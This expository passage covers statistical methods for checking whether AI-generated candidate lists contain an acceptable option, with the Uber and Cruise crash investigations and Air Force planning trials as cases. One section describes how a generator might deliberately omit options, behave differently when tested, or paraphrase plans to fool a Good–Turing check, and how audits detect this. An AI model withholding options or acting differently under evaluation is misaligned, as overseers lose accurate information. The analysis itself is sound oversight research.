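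Across eight models and three datasets, average failure rates stayed just within MiRD's bounds. In a typical case, with five samples per TriviaQA question, the failure rate was 4.86% and the bound was 4.91%. This close match is limited evidence because Hu and colleagues randomly divided each dataset into calibration and test questions 500 times, which makes the two groups exchangeable by design and gives them the same failure rate on average. SAFER's experiments also draw both groups from one dataset. Such tests can reveal a mistake in the mathematics or the code, but not a difference between the calibration questions and the ones users will ask.

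### How many cases a one-in-a-million claim needs

To claim with 95% confidence that sampling fails in at most one case in a million, a team needs enough cases without a failure that (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ ≤ 0.05. This gives

**N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 2,996,000.**

A single failure in the three million cases raises the number required to about 4.7 million. If a person needs one minute to judge each case, three million cases take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. To be likely to pass, the system must also fail much less often than claimed. A system with a failure rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through three million cases without a failure, while one with a rate of one in ten million has a 74% chance.

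MiRD's formula gives a failure rate of one in a million after 999,999 cases with no failures. But a system with twice that rate would also show no failures in 14% of such tests.

Under the rule of three, if n cases contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to customer-service conversations, stopping data collection when 150 in a row reach no new kind of decision, which limits the rate of conversations that do to about 2%. It adds that the rule assumes n is fixed in advance, so checking after every conversation makes the 95% approximate. The same problem arises when a team tests for sampling failures until it gets a long enough run without one. A generator that fails in 3% of cases will take about 3,200 cases on average to produce 150 successes in a row, and the team could then wrongly report a failure rate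 below 2%.

### How the definition of "acceptable" changes the count

All these calculations assume the labels are correct, but the earlier TriviaQA figures from Hu and colleagues showed how much results depend on the standard for a correct answer. The table adds results for the same model and questions with fewer samples and a second kind of standard. Three rows use a similarity score between the sampled answer and the reference answer. The last row uses a language-inference model, which accepts an answer if either text implies the other and neither contradicts the other.

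| Standard for an acceptable answer | Sampling failure, 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.5 | 1.07% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| Similarity of 0.6 | 4.86% | 3.40% | 2.35% |
| Similarity of 0.7 | 13.49% | 10.06% | 7.57% |
| Inference model | 17.79% | 13.81% | 10.73% |

With 20 samples, raising the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the measured failure rate by 17. Quadrupling the number of samples at a threshold of 0.7 cuts that rate by less than half. A team under pressure to report high coverage could therefore gain far more by lowering the threshold than by improving the system, and the statistical bound would be equally valid for either threshold.

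Other studies of TriviaQA report even higher figures. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* drew 50 answers per question from three small models and found no match for the reference answer on 19% to 32% of questions. The models, questions and prompts differ from those in Hu and colleagues' work, so the matching rule explains only part of the gap. The researchers had an AI judge recheck answers the rule had rejected, but did not validate all the answers the rule had accepted. Such a check corrects answers wrongly counted as failures but leaves some wrongly counted as successes, so it tends to raise measured coverage.

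A false match does little harm in a trivia quiz but can be dangerous when a robot acts on it. A plan to microwave the metal bowl differs by one word from a plan to microwave the plastic bowl, so both could easily pass a text-similarity check.

### Estimating unseen answers without labels

A labelled sample gives an average rate, but users also want to know whether the list for the current case is missing something. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, needs no label for that case. It divides the number of answers that appeared exactly once by the number of samples. If exactly three answers appeared once each in twenty samples, the estimated chance that the next sample would be a new answer is 3/20, or about 15%.

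The estimate works because answers seen once are a sign of others with similar probability that have not yet turned up. An answer with probability p appears exactly once in t samples with probability t × p × (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹. Dividing by t and adding over all answers gives

**Σ p × (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹,**

which is the expected total probability of the answers still unseen after t − 1 samples. For t samples the estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/t.

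A single estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error limit of 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N), which holds with probability 1 − γ after N samples. For 20 samples and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.18, which is too large to constrain a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,600 samples. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the estimate to decide when to stop restarting a clustering algorithm, warns that a rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early when there are few samples.

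*CITE* (2026) bounds the probability of any single unseen answer rather than the total probability of all unseen answers. Unlike the rule of three, the bound remains valid if the system checks it after every sample, but it is wide. With an overall error allowance of 5%, an unseen answer could still have a probability of up to 24% after 20 samples.

The estimate also depends on which answers count as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping by wording leaves paraphrases separate, so more answers seem to appear only once and the estimate rises. Grouping too broadly lowers the estimate. If the system treats the metal-bowl and plastic-bowl plans as one answer, it cannot detect that the safe one is missing.

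### Deciding when to stop and when to admit a gap

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, build a full method on this estimate. It first decides how many samples each question deserves. The expected benefit of one more sample is the fall in the total probability of unseen answers, which they estimate as

**2 × (number of answers seen exactly twice) / t².**

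With two such answers in twenty samples, another sample would lower the unseen probability by about one percentage point. The principle is to keep sampling while this benefit is above a cutoff, chosen on calibration data so that the average number of samples stays within a budget. (No answer can appear twice in one sample, so in practice the system needs a few samples before the estimate is any use.)

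The method then includes or omits a catch-all label, "Everything Else". A sampled answer's score is one minus its estimated probability, and the catch-all's score is two minus the Good–Turing estimate. The catch-all therefore always scores higher than any sampled answer, and it enters a set only when the conformal threshold is above 1 and the Good–Turing estimate for that question is large enough.

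The coverage guarantee holds even if the Good–Turing estimates are poor, because conformal calibration works with any score. However, the guarantee counts a set as correct whenever it includes the catch-all, so poor estimates make the sets less informative. Noorani and colleagues compared their method with Quach and colleagues' Conformal Language Modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, after adding the catch-all to both and matching the average number of samples. The last column below is the coverage rate minus the share of sets with the catch-all, which gives the share of cases where the set contained the right answer without the catch-all.

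| Task and coverage target | Method | Sets with the catch-all | Right answer in a set without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, 60% | Conformal Language Modeling | 40% | 18% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 38% | 30% |
| | Noorani and colleagues | 7% | 54% |
| Grade-school mathematics, 95% | Conformal Language Modeling | 70% | 23% |
| | SCOPE-Gen | 61% | 32% |
| | Noorani and colleagues | 16% | 79% |
| Dates, 70% | Conformal Language Modeling | 32% | 36% |
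| | SCOPE-Gen | 51% | 27% |
| | Noorani and colleagues | 25% | 46% |

These are large gains, though each dataset has only 250 to 300 questions and the competing methods were not designed to use a catch-all.

### Twenty identical wrong answers

If a model gives the same wrong answer twenty times, no answer has appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that its next answer will be new is zero. The estimate doesn't measure whether any answer is correct. A model with a firm false belief may be unlikely to give a new answer, so the estimate can be about right even though every candidate is wrong.

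The estimate of zero is also uncertain. If twenty samples all give the same answer, the chance that any one sample would differ could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A high estimate need not indicate danger, because a model asked to name a river may give twenty different correct answers, which would produce an estimate of 100%.

Confident errors can make the catch-all useless. With 400 calibration questions, 40 of which have no right answer among the samples, and a coverage target of 95%, the threshold is the 381st lowest score, which is the 21st lowest of the 40 catch-all scores. If the model repeated a single wrong answer on each of 30 of those 40 questions, those 30 have an estimate of zero and the maximum score of 2. The threshold is then 2, so every set includes the catch-all.

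*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* tested how well several signals identify questions whose right answer is missing from the generated candidates, across 29 model and dataset combinations. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen question with a missing answer above one whose right answer is present, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

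| Signal or rule | AUROC | Sets with the catch-all | Share of those where the answer was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.550 | 88% | 37% |
| Noorani and colleagues' calibration | not reported | 85% | 38% |
| Detector trained on labelled questions | 0.780 | 46% | 57% |

The Good–Turing estimate was barely better than guessing. This may differ from the earlier results because most of these datasets test facts, and a model that has learned a wrong fact is likely to repeat it, whereas errors in multi-step reasoning tend to scatter over many answers. The trained detector did better because it learned from labelled questions, so it depends on new questions resembling those.

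### When conditions change

MiRD and SAFER both assume exchangeability, and both papers name a change in the questions as a limitation. In the worked example at the start, 10% of prompts are hard, and twenty samples contain nothing acceptable on about 9.8% of prompts. MiRD's formula would give about 10% on average. If the share of hard prompts later rises to 30%, sampling fails on 29% of all prompts, but the earlier 10% figure does not reflect the change. In general, if a fraction d of the cases is replaced by cases of another kind, the failure rate can rise by as much as d.

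Thresholds calibrated on one dataset may not hold on another. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds on one dataset to keep the error rate among returned answers at or below 10%, then applied them to another dataset. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. The study measures errors in returned answers, not candidate coverage, but both kinds of check depend on new data resembling the calibration data.

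Part of the problem was that the models erred on at least 40% of the new questions. If a system answers a share p of them with at most 10% errors, the overall error rate can be at most 0.1p + (1 − p), even if the model was wrong on every refused question. This bound must be at least 0.4, so the system must refuse at least a third of the questions. A monitor that received the outcome of every case, including those it refused, and refused whenever it could not certify the limit, met the target in all 16 transfers. Kotte proves that no procedure can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it receives outcomes only for the answers it gives. A team that monitors candidate coverage would likewise benefit from labeling a random sample of live cases, including refusals.

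The Good–Turing estimate has an advantage in unfamiliar conditions because it uses fresh samples from the case at hand and needs no calibration data. But how it relates to correctness may still change. The model might vary its answers more, which raises the estimate, or it might repeat one familiar wrong answer, which lowers it.

### Rare and severe cases

If emergencies arise in one case in 10,000, a random set of 400 calibration cases has only a 4% chance of including one. The bound will therefore usually be the same whether or not the generator offers an acceptable action in emergencies.

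Testing emergencies separately requires far fewer test cases. If no sampling failure occurs in 299 emergencies, the failure rate among emergencies is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Since emergencies make up one case in 10,000, they then add at most one in a million to the overall failure rate. But random sampling would need about three million cases to find 299 emergencies, so the team has to collect or simulate them on purpose. The result then depends on whether the collected emergencies resemble real ones, and on whether the team thought of the kinds of emergency that actually occur.

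Counting failures also ignores how bad they are. MiRD's proof extends to losses of different sizes if the 1 for the unknown case is replaced by B, the largest possible loss. The bound is then (total loss + B)/(N + 1). If a fatal accident counts as 1,000 ordinary failures, 400 cases without any loss give a bound of about 2.5 ordinary failures per case, which is worse than an ordinary failure every time. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 100,000 such cases.

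### A generator that omits options on purpose

One strength of the direct count against deliberate omission is that a case with no acceptable candidate counts as a failure whether the model was unable or unwilling to produce one. Its weakness, as with debate, is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested, in which case calibration cases and live cases are no longer exchangeable.

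Auditing the logs of live cases prevents the model from treating audited cases differently, because it has already written its candidates before anyone picks which cases to check. Rare omissions are still hard to catch. If the model leaves out the acceptable option in one case in 1,000, an audit of 400 cases has a 33% chance of including at least one such case, and an audit needs about 3,000 cases to raise that chance to 95%.

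Good–Turing offers almost no protection against a generator that withholds options, since the generator supplies all the evidence. An option that the model always withholds has zero probability of appearing next, so the estimate correctly leaves it out. If the model writes its whole list at once, it could also repeat each plan in different words. No plan would then appear only once after the paraphrases are grouped, and the estimated probability of a new option would be zero.

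### Comparing the list with an independent one

Detecting an option that the generator never offers requires a list from another source. In the simplest audit, experts list acceptable actions for each case before they see the system's candidates, because people who see a list first tend to underestimate what is missing from it, as the fault-tree study showed.

Such an audit can also distinguish cases where the generator missed an acceptable action from cases where none existed, which the direct count lumps together. If 60 of 1,000 cases have no acceptable candidate and the experts find an acceptable action in 45 of them, more samples or a better model could help with those 45. The other 15 may have had no acceptable action, in which case only a reject option or a safe fallback could help.

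Question-answering datasets allow a basic version of this comparison, because people compiled the reference answers without consulting the model. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, the conformal target was 90%, but the reference answer appeared among 50 samples for only 21% to 37% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, depending on the model. In 16 of the 18 main combinations of model and dataset, the final sets covered exactly the same share of questions as the samples, so the entire shortfall came from answers missing from the samples. This check works when a question has one right answer, but a planning problem may have many acceptable actions, and checking against a single reference would then count good plans as failures.

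A second AI model could write the independent list more cheaply, but the two models may overlook the same things. The same study compared Qwen3-8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, which come from three different developers. On average, two models either both produced the reference answer or both missed it on 81% of questions. If their successes and failures had been independent, they would have agreed on 50% to 53%. If two models each miss 45% of the answers and agree 81% of the time, the second misses 79% of the answers that the first misses, so its list would reveal only about a fifth of the first model's omissions.

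## Cases from vehicles and military planning

Crash investigators do something close to auditing a system against an independent list. They work out what the system could have done or predicted and compare this with what its design allowed.

### The Tempe crash and a missing prediction

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

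The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to "other" objects and assumed they would stay where they were. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their movement that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions.

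The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
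| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Here the candidate set was the list of paths the car predicted for the pedestrian, and none of them took her across the road. The car therefore did not brake for her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible.

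The system was also designed without the option of braking hard just to soften an impact. It could use only about three-quarters of the braking force available on that road, and it had to apply that force gradually. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking in case of a false alarm. If its permitted braking could not then prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

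The car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that full braking, starting 0.2 seconds after the system recognised the emergency, would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking system switched off during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and the system avoided a collision in 17.

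The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the missing prediction, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and weak state oversight. The missing prediction belongs under risk assessment. Uber trained its operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they encountered this routinely, so the company knew about a behaviour that its software did not list as a goal.

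After the crash, Uber added that goal and made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. But the software also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the added goal contributed.

### The San Francisco crash and the wrong fallback

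Designers often deal with missing options by adding a default action, such as stopping or pulling over, that the system can always take. But the default action can itself cause harm, as it did in a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

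The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. After a collision, the taxi's software selected a response, such as an emergency stop or pulling over in the outermost lane, according to the type and severity of the impact. The woman was so low and close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, rated it as less severe and selected pulling over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not accept that position because of an error in its map.

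An acceptable fallback was available, but the software did not choose it. This was a selection failure in which the system lacked the information that a person was under the car. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The taxi stopped only when the resistance of her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault response.

Pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe state after something goes wrong. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal. Reaching such a stop can also cause harm, as it did here.

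Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a software update that would have kept the taxi where it was. That would have been the right response in this crash, but a stationary car can block traffic or emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise to favour moving them out of the way, and recommends waiting briefly for remote staff before moving a car after a collision. In San Francisco, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over. Even with a better default, the software must recognise when that default is dangerous.

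### Safety filters and recursive feasibility

Control engineers have a more rigorous version of the default action. A *safety filter* checks each action a controller proposes and replaces it with a backup if necessary. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) defines a version that accepts an action only if it leads to a state from which the backup can still avoid failure, and otherwise applies the backup immediately. *Shielding* is a closely related method researchers first proposed for reinforcement learning.

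Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 25 metres away, and the backup is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 10 metres to stop. The controller proposes holding its speed for one second, which would leave a gap of 15 metres, so the filter accepts. A second later, the controller proposes the same again. This would leave only 5 metres, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops 5 metres from the obstacle.

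The proof that this always works uses a safety margin. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking rate, then

**margin = d − v² / (2b).**

The filter accepts only actions that keep the margin at zero or above. Braking keeps the margin constant, because each metre the car travels also shortens its remaining stopping distance by one metre. So if the margin is zero or above now, braking will keep it there. A safe action at one step therefore guarantees a safe action at the next, a property called *recursive feasibility*. Candidate coverage for safety is then 100% in every permitted state, however bad the controller's proposals are.

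A filter that tests its backup by simulation must also simulate far enough ahead. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires the simulated period to be longer than the time needed to stop, which is two seconds in the example. If the filter simulated only one second and the gap was 8 metres, the simulated car would brake for 7.5 metres without a collision, and the filter would wrongly classify the backup as safe. More generally, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the guarantee for filters that plan ahead holds only if the plan ends in a set of states that the system can stay in, such as standing still.

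Safety filters with the same guarantee can differ in how often they intervene. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the controller's action unchanged. A larger set means fewer interventions.

### What the proof needs from the model of the world

The proof applies to a model of the car and its surroundings, and the model can be wrong about either. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 17 metres to stop. The filter in the example would begin braking 15 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 3 metres per second.

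The car must also start in a permitted state. If a person steps out 8 metres ahead, the margin is −2 metres and braking cannot prevent a collision. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no fixed policy can guarantee safety for all time from outside the largest safe set. The best remaining action is the one that does the least harm, but a filter that only separates safe states from unsafe ones cannot identify it. Uber's system had a similar gap because it did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

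In San Francisco, the taxi entered such a state almost immediately. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided the woman only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had just landed in its lane. It sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before impact.

A designer has to decide what the model assumes about how other people might move. If it assumes that anyone nearby could enter the lane at any moment, the car may have to crawl past every pedestrian. If it assumes that people cross only at crosswalks, the safety proof doesn't cover the Tempe crash, where the pedestrian was crossing elsewhere. A safety filter using Uber's predicted paths would have let the car continue at about 44 mph until roughly 1.5 seconds before impact.

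The safety guarantee also depends on the definition of failure. If the model counts only new collisions as failures, it classifies pulling over with a person under the car as safe. Recursive feasibility replaces the assumption that the controller will propose a safe action with the assumption that the model includes every relevant danger.

### How often such failures occur

The two investigations show that these failures happen and how, but not how often. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many of those trips involved someone crossing away from a crosswalk and how often an operator took over. The fleet's earlier crash record did not reveal this kind of failure either. In 33 of the 37 previous crashes and incidents in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car.

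Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles, and the San Francisco crash was their first to injure a pedestrian. One event in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million. Cruise narrowed this range by reviewing past driving data and running simulations, and estimated that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate depends on whether the simulations included the right situations, which is difficult to check for a kind of crash the designers had not planned for.

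Investigations also usually begin with harm or a near miss. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, examined how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after receiving two crash reports and finding two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. If a car fails to predict that someone will cross but the person stops at the kerb, there is usually no incident to report.

### Air Force trials of generated plans

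Military trials can test many cases, so they could measure how often a list of generated options lacks a good one. Since 2025, the US Air Force has run the DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) series, in which software helps staff make battle-management decisions. After the first trial, an Air Force colonel said machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decision quality, as Henley reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025).

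In the second trial, the task was to plan how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of people. A general was more cautious, telling Breaking Defense (2025) that the software was about 400 times faster than human staff but that not all of its plans would work.

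The third trial produced better results. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best of several machines with typical human performance, so they probably overstate the advantage of an average system. The colonel in charge said the team saw no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with subtle errors by planning software in other recent Air Force tests.

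These figures measure speed, number and viability, but not how often a list had no viable plan or left out a better one. The share of viable plans does not determine candidate coverage. If people write two plans for each problem and exactly one of each pair is viable, only 50% of their plans are viable, but every list contains a viable one. A machine whose plans are 97% viable could produce no viable plan for 3% of problems if all its failures fell on the same problems.

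As with repeated samples from one model, longer lists help only if the plans fail for different reasons. If 70% of plans are valid but all the plans for a given problem succeed or fail together, six of 20 problems have no valid plan, even with 300 plans each. The second trial gives some evidence of shared errors. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw accounted for more than two-thirds of the invalid ones.

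The task definition also limits which options are listed. Software that plans how to strike given targets may never offer the option of not striking them. Staff can still choose not to strike, but people tend to underestimate how much a list leaves out. Human teams in the Air Force already generate plans, and an audit could use those plans as its independent list if the teams and the software worked on the same problems.
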